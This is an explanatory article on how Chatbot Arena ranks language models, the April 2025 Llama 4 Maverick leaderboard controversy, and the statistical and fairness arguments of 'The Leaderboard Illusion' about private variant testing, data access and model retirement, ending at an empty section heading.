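# "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the Llama 4 controversy over Chatbot Arena

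## How does Chatbot Arena rank models, and what did Meta submit in April 2025?

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI chat models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Millions of these votes feed a leaderboard that the AI industry watches closely. In April 2025 Meta offered Llama 4 Maverick for download and advertised that it ranked second on the leaderboard, but the score came from a different version that Meta had not released. At the end of that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's practices had been favouring a few large companies for more than a year. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

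The Arena grew out of a doctoral research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Most tests of language models at the time used a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that such questions can leak into the models' training data and poorly match the open-ended requests people make. The Berkeley researchers instead let the public ask the questions, and began collecting votes in April 2023. LMArena, the company that came out of the project, now runs the leaderboard. It renamed itself Arena in early 2026.

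In each "battle", the site picks two models and shows their answers to the user's prompt side by side. The user can vote for one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both until they can choose a winner. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Answers that mention a model's maker can reveal its identity, so the organisers filter out conversations that contain names such as GPT or Anthropic.

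The companies and laboratories that enter models (the providers) have a lot at stake in the rankings. Simon Willison, a software developer and independent AI researcher, wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. The stakes have grown since. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, as reported in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

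### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor one number for its strength and lets the difference between two numbers set the chance of winning. If models A and B have Arena scores R_A and R_B, then, setting ties aside, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

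P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so A wins 1/1.56 of the time, or about 64%. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%. A lead of 10 points gives just over 51%, so a voter would struggle to tell apart models with similar scores on the leaderboard.

The number 400 comes from Elo, the chess rating system, which the first version of the leaderboard used. People still call a model's Arena score its "Elo". Elo adjusts two players' ratings after every game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. It uses all the battles together to find the scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. Some pairs of models meet more often than others, so the calculation gives more weight to battles between pairs the site was less likely to draw.

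Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so LMArena publishes it with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values that narrows as votes come in. In the method that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If one model scores 1410 and another 1400, each give or take 8 points, their intervals overlap, and both rank first as long as no other model's interval lies wholly above either of theirs.

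An interval of this kind accounts for little besides random variation in the votes. Taking the scores at face value requires further assumptions, and Singh and colleagues base much of their criticism on three of them. First, the results used in the calculation must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance. Second, conditions must stay stable, since a win on last year's mostly English prompts may not carry over to this year's mix of languages and tasks. Third, the battles must connect the models. Two models that never met can still be ranked meaningfully if they share opponents, directly or through a chain. But if the models fall into two groups with no battles between them, or one group wins every battle against the other, the calculation has no unique, finite answer.

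### Llama 4 Maverick, from second place to 32nd

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*, Meta presented Maverick as a rival to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". On the same page, Meta invited readers to download Maverick that day. The score of 1417 put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o.

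Meta's fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", but a reader could easily take its score for that of the downloadable model. The news site TechCrunch was the first to report the fine print, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Willison told The Verge that the model's second place had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print.

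Many users had noticed on their own that the model in the Arena behaved very differently from the one other services hosted, even with the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) that Meta recommended. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter post from the days after the launch, traced the difference to the "experimental chat version" in Meta's announcement and said Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the downloadable Maverick also lacked the Arena version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

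LMArena responded within three days of the launch. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it released the results of more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, with prompts, answers and votes, and promised to add the downloadable model to the leaderboard. It also partly blamed Meta, saying the company "should have made it clearer" that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference".

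The battles supported what users had been saying. The experimental Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A reviewer for the technology site Beebom read the battles and was troubled by the voters as well as by Meta. In *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, the reviewer says users consistently preferred answers that were wordy and often wrong. This is one reader's impression and isn't backed by a count of errors, but anyone could check it against the published battles.

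By 12 April the downloadable Maverick had its own entry on the leaderboard, and The Decoder reported that it ranked 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The drop of thirty places was probably less serious than it looks. The Decoder pointed out that neighbouring models' scores often differ only marginally, so a model can fall many ranks by losing a modest number of points. It also questioned the middle of the table, where the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model did better on other tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time. It has since fallen to 160th of 248. The released model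 therefore seems to have been respectable for April 2025, though well below second in the world.

### How much of the score was style?

The gap between the two versions does not cleanly measure how much a charming style helps a model with voters, since Meta may have changed more than tone and layout. LMArena already had a tool, "style control", that addresses part of this question. It is a second way of computing the scores that tries to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike.

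As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the method adds extra terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In simplified form, the chance that A beats B becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths, and z is the difference in style between their answers, measured by length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The weights γ, which are estimated together with the strengths, show how much each of these features sways voters. If long answers tend to win more often than the models' strengths would predict, the weight on length accounts for the extra wins, and models that won some votes because of length lose points.

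The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) gives a larger value when the answers are short. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33.

Length influenced voters far more than any of the formatting features. When Li and colleagues first applied the method, small models with a polished style, such as GPT-4o-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

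With style control, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, with 1307 points, according to The Decoder. The 110-point difference between its two scores doesn't measure the effect of style, because the scores come from separate calculations. Fifth is still far above the released model's 32nd place, which suggests that length and formatting explain only part of the experimental version's advantage. The comparison is rough, because the 32nd place came a few days later and may not match the released model's rank under style control.

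Warmth may explain some of the rest. Later in April, LMArena extended the method to emojis and tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to sort answers into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive", and added these classes and the number of emojis to the calculation. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 ranked lower than on the ordinary leaderboard, while the more sober Claude 3.7 ranked higher.

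Length again had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, about eight times the weight for headers. A very positive tone helped a little (0.029) and a negative one hurt (−0.043). The weight for emojis was practically zero (−0.004). Meta's model was known for its emojis, but across the Arena as a whole they seem to have won no extra votes once the calculation accounted for length and tone. Before that adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time.

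Both analyses are observational, as Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues acknowledge. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and often better, so correcting for length can take away credit that a model deserves. The correction can also miss kinds of appeal that nobody has thought to measure. Users can also legitimately prefer friendly, thorough answers from a chatbot. Willison made a more practical complaint to The Verge, that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that received it.

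### Meta's defence

Meta did not dispute that the two versions differed. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the Arena version was a chat-optimised one that "also performs well on LMArena". Meta's announcement also described it as an "experimental chat version", and the leaderboard entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accepted that the label was correct but objected that it did not make clear that the results did not apply to the free model. That objection seems right, since "experimental" implies that a model is unfinished but not that it is unavailable to the reader.

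There was also a separate, more serious rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions from the benchmarks it reported. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users saw to hosting services that were still getting their installations to work properly. These problems could well explain why the downloadable model did better on one service than on another, but they cannot explain why it differed from the Arena version, which Meta itself said was a different model.

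In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that he was referring to the use of different models for different benchmarks, a practice not limited to the Arena. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

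This is the bluntest admission from anyone so senior at Meta. However, LeCun was leaving on poor terms, and he had said not long before that he had hardly been involved in the language models since the first Llama. His account adds little about the Arena beyond what Meta had conceded within days of the launch. If it is accurate, the bigger news is that the published results may not all have come from the same Llama 4 model. It does not support the rumour about training on test questions.

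### Did Meta break a rule?

The Verge wrote that Meta's conduct "isn't explicitly against LMArena's rules", and heise online that nothing specifically forbade customised versions. The written policy mostly supports them, but it leaves LMArena in an awkward position.

Under a May 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, limited the public leaderboard to models that third parties could use. A model qualified if people could download its weights (the trained parameters), call it through a programming interface, or use it in a public service such as a chatbot. Providers could also test unreleased models, but only under an anonymous label. LMSYS would then report the score privately to the provider and remove the model from the site.

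On a plain reading of the policy, Meta's experimental Maverick should not have been on the public leaderboard under Meta's name, because it was not publicly available. But this rule covered what the organisers would list, and they listed the model. The policy did not require providers to release the exact version they had tested, or to explain a customised version in their advertising. LMArena published a further policy document in December 2024, but Singh and colleagues still found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the publicly available version.

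In April, LMArena said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", which stops short of alleging a breach. A few weeks later, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* was firmer, maintaining that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. If so, LMArena failed to apply its own policy to one of the most prominent entries on the leaderboard.

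In its April statement, LMArena announced new rules but gave no details beyond a commitment to "fair, reproducible evaluations". By the middle of 2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* required listed models to be "generally available to the public" and asked for transparent pricing and documentation for models accessed through an API. Third-party services built on other companies' models had to disclose those models and remain unchanged while listed. The policy still did not explicitly require the tested version of a provider's own model to be the same as the public version.

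That requirement was in place by 30 April 2026, the date of the policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A provider may now have a score published up to two weeks before a model's general release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is "identical to the model they intend to release publicly". If the two differ, LMArena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The provider must also keep the model available to LMArena for at least 30 days. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still contained all of these rules in October 2026.

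If these rules had applied in April 2025, Meta would have had to either release the experimental version or do without its public score. Enforcement still depends on providers telling the truth and on someone noticing if the released model differs from the one tested. People noticed the difference with Maverick within a few days, partly because anyone could download the released model and compare it. They might take longer with a model that its maker offers only as a service.

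The current policy still lets providers test several variants of a model under anonymous labels before choosing which one to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta leading up to Llama 4.

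## Does testing many private versions raise a model's score?

Singh and colleagues started counting private variants after a disagreement over Cohere's own models. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which had entered its Command R models in the Arena in March 2024 and its Aya Expanse models that October. Singh and colleagues noticed that Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models and asked the organisers about it in November 2024. In the discussions that followed, they learned that some companies were testing several variants privately.

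Some authors had a commercial interest in the findings, which they disclose. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that also enters models in Chatbot Arena. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper in 2025. Readers can reproduce much of the argument about private testing, since it rests on a count and fairly simple statistics.

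### Counting the hidden variants

LMArena removes private models' battles from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to collect their own. Between January and March 2025, their script recorded 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. It typically asked both models "Who are you?", followed with a question that nearly any model gets right, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The Arena filters out battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the scores.

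"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 codenamed models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. A smaller sample from the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images added 16 more, bringing Meta's total to 43. The paper found only one from xAI and none from academic laboratories.

These attributions depend on the models' answers about their own identity, which can be wrong. LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another company's model, gave answers identifying them as ChatGPT or a Google model, and the team reassigned them because of their names. A model that another company had built on Llama might also give its name as Llama. The evidence is strong for some models, such as one codenamed "kronus", whose answers named Meta 73 times. But seven of Meta's 27 were called "unicorn-engine" plus a number, and each was attributed to Meta based on only one to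 four answers. Another 14 models never gave a usable answer.

The three-month period also ended just before the Llama 4 launch, so Meta's private testing was probably near its peak, while testing by companies with no upcoming launch was not. "The Leaderboard Illusion" acknowledges this.

Even so, the broad finding seems to hold. LMArena has not disputed the Meta count, and it confirmed in a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that it "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4". The audit could not capture the variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows whether the experimental Maverick scored highest of the 27, or by how much.

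### What is the best of fifty worth?

In "best-of-N selection", a provider tests N variants and publishes only the one with the highest score. This raises the published score in two ways. The winner may really be better than the others, and it may also have been lucky with its votes.

The luck is easier to calculate. In the derivation that Singh and colleagues give, a model that has collected n votes against opponents of equal strength has a score with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of:

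347.4 / √n

With 3,000 votes that comes to about 6.3 points. If a provider enters 50 identical copies of a model, their scores will scatter around the true value in a bell curve. The highest of the 50 will be on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, which is about 14 points.

Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points because they use an approximation that gives results that are too high for numbers as small as 50. LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and estimated a gain of around 11 points. So for identical copies, the two estimates differ by only a few points.

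Real variants differ, though, because developers change the training data, the settings or the final stages of training. In the paper's example, the variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the noise raises the total standard deviation to √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The best of 50 variants now scores about 47 points above the average variant. True differences make up 400/440 of the variance, so on average about 43 of those points reflect real quality and 4 are luck.

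The same calculation for other numbers of variants, in Arena points and with 3,000 votes each, gives:

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical (all luck) | Gain if true scores vary by 20 | Real quality | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

These gains are large relative to the gaps between top models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

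The table assumes that each variant's luck is independent, which is not always true. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies how many hidden variants there can be before a published lead stops being good evidence. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores on a fixed test rise and fall together, and picking the highest gains less. In the paper's illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants require the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. In the Arena, however, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so independence is probably a fair approximation.

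The 20-point spread is a bigger weakness because it largely determines the result, and nobody has measured it for the companies concerned. The comparison with an average variant also overstates the advantage of Arena testing, because a company without access to the Arena would still choose its release with internal tests and would presumably do better than picking at random. The advantage from Arena testing itself is therefore smaller than 43 points, by an unknown amount.

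### The disputed 100 points

The second version of "The Leaderboard Illusion" gives two inconsistent figures for the gain in its simulation: about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, and about 50 points from 20 in the main text and appendix. The box looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is more than the gap between first and twentieth place in early 2026. The abstract that Singh and colleagues published with NeurIPS gives no figure for the gain.

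LMArena disputed the 100-point claim in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objecting that the simulation simply drew scores from a bell curve and that the authors' choice of width determined the answer. The revised paper describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, but the result still depends most on the assumed spread between variants.

LMArena's more important objection is that the simulation did not separate luck from the choice of a better model. It argued that the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in, and that choosing a better model "is not a problem" because a benchmark is meant to help people find the best model.

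LMArena is mostly right about luck. If the best of the 50 identical copies gained a 14-point bonus over its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes would roughly halve the bonus, and 27,000 more would reduce it to between one and two points. But a company advertises its rank on launch day, when the bonus is largest. LMArena acknowledges in its reply that it used to announce a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. A model's first public score could therefore be based on the same votes used to select it.

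Singh and colleagues responded to the point about quality in an appendix that treats identical and differing variants separately. They consider differing variants the realistic case, and stress that the gain from testing them does not vanish, however many votes are cast. That is correct, but they misleadingly call the whole gain "bias". If voters really prefer the chosen variant, its high score accurately measures their preference.

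Private testing still raises a question of fairness. Singh and colleagues simulate two families of models, where family A is slightly weaker on average than family B. Provider A tests several variants and publishes the best, while provider B enters one model without testing it first. A then ranks above B. This doesn't mislead readers who want to use the published model, since voters do prefer A's model to B's, but it does mislead readers who take the leaderboard as evidence of which company builds better models.

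"Quality" here means appeal to Arena voters, so picking the winner of 27 trials will favour whatever those voters like, including the long, friendly answers that helped the experimental Maverick. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena said that if pre-release testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

### Two tests on the live Arena

Singh and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

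LMArena objected that "The Leaderboard Illusion" had left out the confidence intervals, which overlap, and that the difference was ordinary noise. The revised paper includes the intervals, and they support LMArena's objection. If they are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would score about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. This doesn't really weaken the paper's argument that a provider can benefit from ordinary noise if it is allowed to keep the higher score and hide the lower one.

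The second test used two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been strong candidates for release. They scored 1059 (±20 or so) and 1097 (±27 or so), and nine other models scored between them. The intervals barely overlap, and the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, which suggests that the variants really did differ in their appeal to voters.

Two pairs of models from one company are enough to show that testing many private versions can raise a model's score, but they don't show the average gain or how much Meta's or Google's variants differed.

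### Was private testing open to everyone?

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many variants as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred providers. LMArena rejects both claims. It says any provider may submit as many variants as it likes, capacity permitting, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more models. It also says its policy on unreleased models has been public since 1 March 2024.

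The policy was public, but the steps LMSYS set out for anonymous testing refer to a single model. LMArena promised in its reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the old wording was unclear. A company could have read the policy carefully in 2024 without realising that a rival might enter 27 variants before one launch.

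LMArena also cited the nine pre-release models it had tested for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This shows that Cohere could get access once it asked. It is weaker evidence that access had been equal before then, because Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested a private variant until that period and entered its variants on the main leaderboard as experiments for the study.

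The evidence of favouritism in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is also indirect. The paper infers from the absence of academic laboratories that only some providers knew about the option, but a university group may not have ten finished candidates to compare. It also argues that Google was probably testing several variants at once in November 2024, because Google took first place on the 14th, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it with another model on the 21st. Google probably was, but that doesn't show that anyone had refused other providers the same opportunity. The evidence fits a practice that LMArena explained badly at least as well as it fits deliberate preference.

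### What the authors asked for and what changed

Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish the score of every privately tested variant, with no option to withdraw it, and set a public limit on how many variants each provider can test at once, for example three. They accept that companies have good reasons to test models anonymously before release.

A cap on the number of variants would shrink the advantage. Under the assumptions in the table, the best of three variants gains about 18 points, compared with 47 for the best of 50. Publishing every score would leave the advantage in place, but readers could see it and discount a narrow lead that came from dozens of attempts.

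LMArena adopted neither. Instead, it promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. By the audit's count for the main leaderboard, Meta had tested 27 models and Google 10, so the rule would have applied to Meta but not to Google.

By mid-2025, LMArena's policy allowed all providers to test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". Under the version of 30 April 2026, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive. This rule is broader because it drops the earlier threshold of 10 variants, but it no longer specifies 2,000 votes.

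The October 2026 policy keeps these rules and sets no limit on the number of variants. Arena still shares the results of anonymous tests only with the provider. A provider can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, a codenamed model gets a public score only if it meets the policy's requirements and the company decides to release it. Losing variants therefore stay hidden, and readers don't learn how many there were.

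According to the policy, a rating can also settle after as few as 1,000 votes, though most models need more. At 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would gain about 25 points by chance. The "preliminary" label matters most for models with so few votes, but only if people who quote the score also quote the label.

Neither version of the policy has a rule on paid evaluation, so readers cannot tell from them whether providers can pay for private tests, or whether paying customers would get more of them than others. This is a significant gap because LMArena ranks the products of its potential customers. In the FAQ, LMArena answers a question about its finances by listing its investors as of May 2025, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm.

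### Entering the same model twice in public

A provider can also get several attempts at a high score by openly entering several copies of one model. Hays and colleagues, a group at MIT, examined what happens when a provider does this and cares only about the rank of the best copy.

Each copy of a model collects its own votes, so it has its own chance of a lucky score. It is also a new competitor, which slightly shifts everyone else's scores. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, the benefit of the extra chance outweighs the effect of this shift, as long as the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. If ten providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

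To estimate the effect on the real leaderboard, they took the Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models, such as the coding leaderboard, and went mainly to models with scores close to those of several others. The simulation assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, an assumption that favours the Arena. It does not show that any company has submitted extra copies to gain places.

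Tied ranks would reduce the advantage, since a few lucky points would rarely place one model above another. The Arena's original method allowed ties, but Hays and colleagues report that by March 2026 it no longer did.

Under their remedy, "You-Rank-We-Rank", each provider ranks its own models, and the Arena caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model ranked above it. Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1400 and copy 2 gets lucky with 1412, copy 2 drops to 1400. The provider had to rank the copies without knowing which would be lucky, so it gains almost nothing by entering the second. The Arena doesn't need to work out which models are copies.

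The method has drawbacks. A provider may not know which of its models is better, and an unlucky score for its first choice would lower the scores of the rest. The provider might also have reason to lie, for instance by ranking an open-weight model above a stronger proprietary one to protect its chances on the open-weight leaderboard. Hays and colleagues offer a variant that ignores the provider's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models. The Arena's October 2026 policy includes no such procedure.

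Hays and colleagues consider private testing useful because it would help providers rank their own models correctly. They agree with LMArena that luck in private tests gives no lasting advantage, provided the public ranking uses only votes cast after release. In its policy, LMArena promises to wait for fresh votes before removing the "preliminary" label, but it does not promise to discard those cast before release.

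## Did large companies get more of the Arena's data, and did it help them?

A private test gives a company data as well as a score. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt users send it in battles. Cohere collected 567,319 requests from the Arena this way. These records show what people ask, but not the rival model's answer or the user's vote.

Providers had to ask LMArena for the votes, and it shared up to 20% of the battles involving their models. Cohere received 43,729 battles this way. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers, as is common for small laboratories, had only this shared data and whatever LMArena published.

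Companies that enter more models collect more data. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts Cohere collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private variant to three.

### Estimating each company's share

Singh and colleagues had no access to LMArena's logs, so they used the battle counts LMArena publishes for each model on the leaderboard. Each battle involves two models, so about 3 million votes represent about 6 million model appearances. OpenAI's models made up an estimated 20.4% of those appearances and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together made up 29.7%, and the 41 open-source models 8.9%.

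The counts leave out private variants that never reached the leaderboard, so they probably understate the shares of companies that tested many of them. They also cover only battles that ended in a vote, although providers receive the prompt whether or not the user votes. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025), the site had served "tens of millions of battle pairings" by the time it had 3 million votes. The companies may therefore have received several times more prompts than the estimate implies, even if their shares were about right.

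The gap in usable data was wider for small laboratories than these percentages suggest, because they could request only a fifth of the battles counted in their share. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, while the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley together had less than 1%. The divide isn't simply between closed and open models, because Meta's Llama models are open-weight.

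LMArena objected to an earlier version of these figures. It quoted the paper as giving open-source models 8.8% of the leaderboard and said the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The lower figure counts only models under permissive licences, while LMArena's also counts open-weight models such as Llama and Google's Gemma. In the revised paper, the two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

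The two sides may also have counted different things. LMArena's post gives the share of battles "involving an open model", which would count a battle between an open and a proprietary model in full, although only one of the two was open. On a literal reading, open models took part in 41% of battles but made up between 20.5% and 41% of appearances, so their share of the data may have been lower than the 38.6% in the revised paper. Either way, proprietary models received most of the data.

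### Why some models appeared more often

Singh and colleagues also used their sample of battles from January to March 2025 to measure sampling rates, the share of a day's battles in which a given model appears. They report each provider's highest rate for any model on any day with at least 100 sampled battles. Some of these peaks were:

| Provider | Model | Battles in the day's sample | Peak rate |
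|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 23 of 182 | 13% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

A peak overstates how often a model usually appears. With 100 battles, a rate of 34% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and picking the highest day favours days that were high by chance. Google also had more chances at a high peak because it had far more models in the sample than Reka. Singh and colleagues criticise this same selection effect in private testing. Still, chance alone would not produce a gap between 34% and 3.3%.

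LMArena does not deny the gap. It says it shows the best models more often, "regardless of provider", because users want access to them. It also shows new models more often so that their scores settle quickly.

A preference for new and strong models largely fits the sample, and explains it better than favouritism towards particular companies would. GPT-4.5 peaked the day after its release. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small open-source model, peaked at about the same rate as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Older models from large companies had low rates: GPT-4o-mini never rose above 4.4%, and Claude 3 Opus never above 1.7%. Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B, one of the models that prompted the original complaint, peaked at 4.1%.

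The policy still gives large companies an advantage. A company that often releases strong models gets more prompts, which may help it build its next model. Frequent sampling makes a model's score more precise but does not directly raise it, because the Arena's calculation adjusts for how often each pair of models is compared.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to return to a rule that its researchers proposed in 2024. The rule favours pairs of models for which one more battle would most reduce the uncertainty about which model would win. If two pairs are equally unpredictable, one with 100 battles so far would come up about eight times as often as one with 400. This would spread votes more evenly and use them more efficiently, but visitors would see more weak models, which is a drawback for a site that depends on volunteers.

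### Models that stopped appearing

LMArena also decides when to retire a model. Its policy at the time allowed this after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues point out that this wording makes decisions nearly impossible to check. It is unclear whether one condition is enough, or which price applies to a model that anyone can download.

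"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that many models had almost stopped appearing in the Arena without any announcement, which it calls silent deprecation. It counts a model as deprecated if the model averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. By this test, 205 of the 243 public models were deprecated, while LMArena's code listed only 47.

The paper describes all 205 models as silently deprecated, but its own breakdown suggests that LMArena announced a minority of these removals. The appendix gives separate rates for announced and silent removals, which imply about 38 announced and 167 silent. The paper's statement that 64% of silently deprecated models were open-weight or open-source fits a total of 167 but not 205.

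The main text gives deprecation rates of 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source models. The appendix implies that the last two figures are swapped, but this makes little difference. The comparison doesn't adjust for age or strength, so it can't show that LMArena retired open models more readily than proprietary models of the same age and strength.

A retired model keeps its old votes, which can distort the ranking of the remaining models. Singh and colleagues illustrate this by simulating 2,000 battles between four models, A to D. Most prompts in the first half come from one type of task, and most in the second half from another. Model D is poor at the first task, beating B 10% of the time and C 30% of the time, but on the second task it beats them 80% and 90% of the time.

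If D stays to the end, its later wins lower the rankings of B and C. If D leaves halfway, the calculation includes the easy early wins of B and C but not their later defeats. B and C then rank higher than they should, and A and D lower, even though no model has changed and nobody has voted dishonestly.

The win rates in this example are invented and the reversal is extreme, so the example doesn't show how far real rankings moved. But the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English did rise, from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian would have been at a disadvantage if it was removed early.

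*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much one model family can affect the rankings of other models. Including or removing all of one family's battles moved other models by up to four places. For 38% of models, the effect was larger than removing the same number of battles at random could produce. Removing all of a family's battles is more drastic than retiring its models, so this does not measure the effect of retirement.

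In their other simulation, Singh and colleagues find a more serious failure. They limit which pairs of seven models can battle, and four of the models end up in the wrong order because too few battles connect them. They do not show that this has happened in the Arena. It seems unlikely as long as old votes still count and new models are added before all the older ones are removed, because the old battles keep the generations connected.

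"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends making retirement fairer by removing the bottom 30% of models in each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) once scores have settled. This would protect the smaller groups, but LMArena might have to drop a proprietary model that is stronger than some of the open models it keeps.

### Does training on Arena data help?

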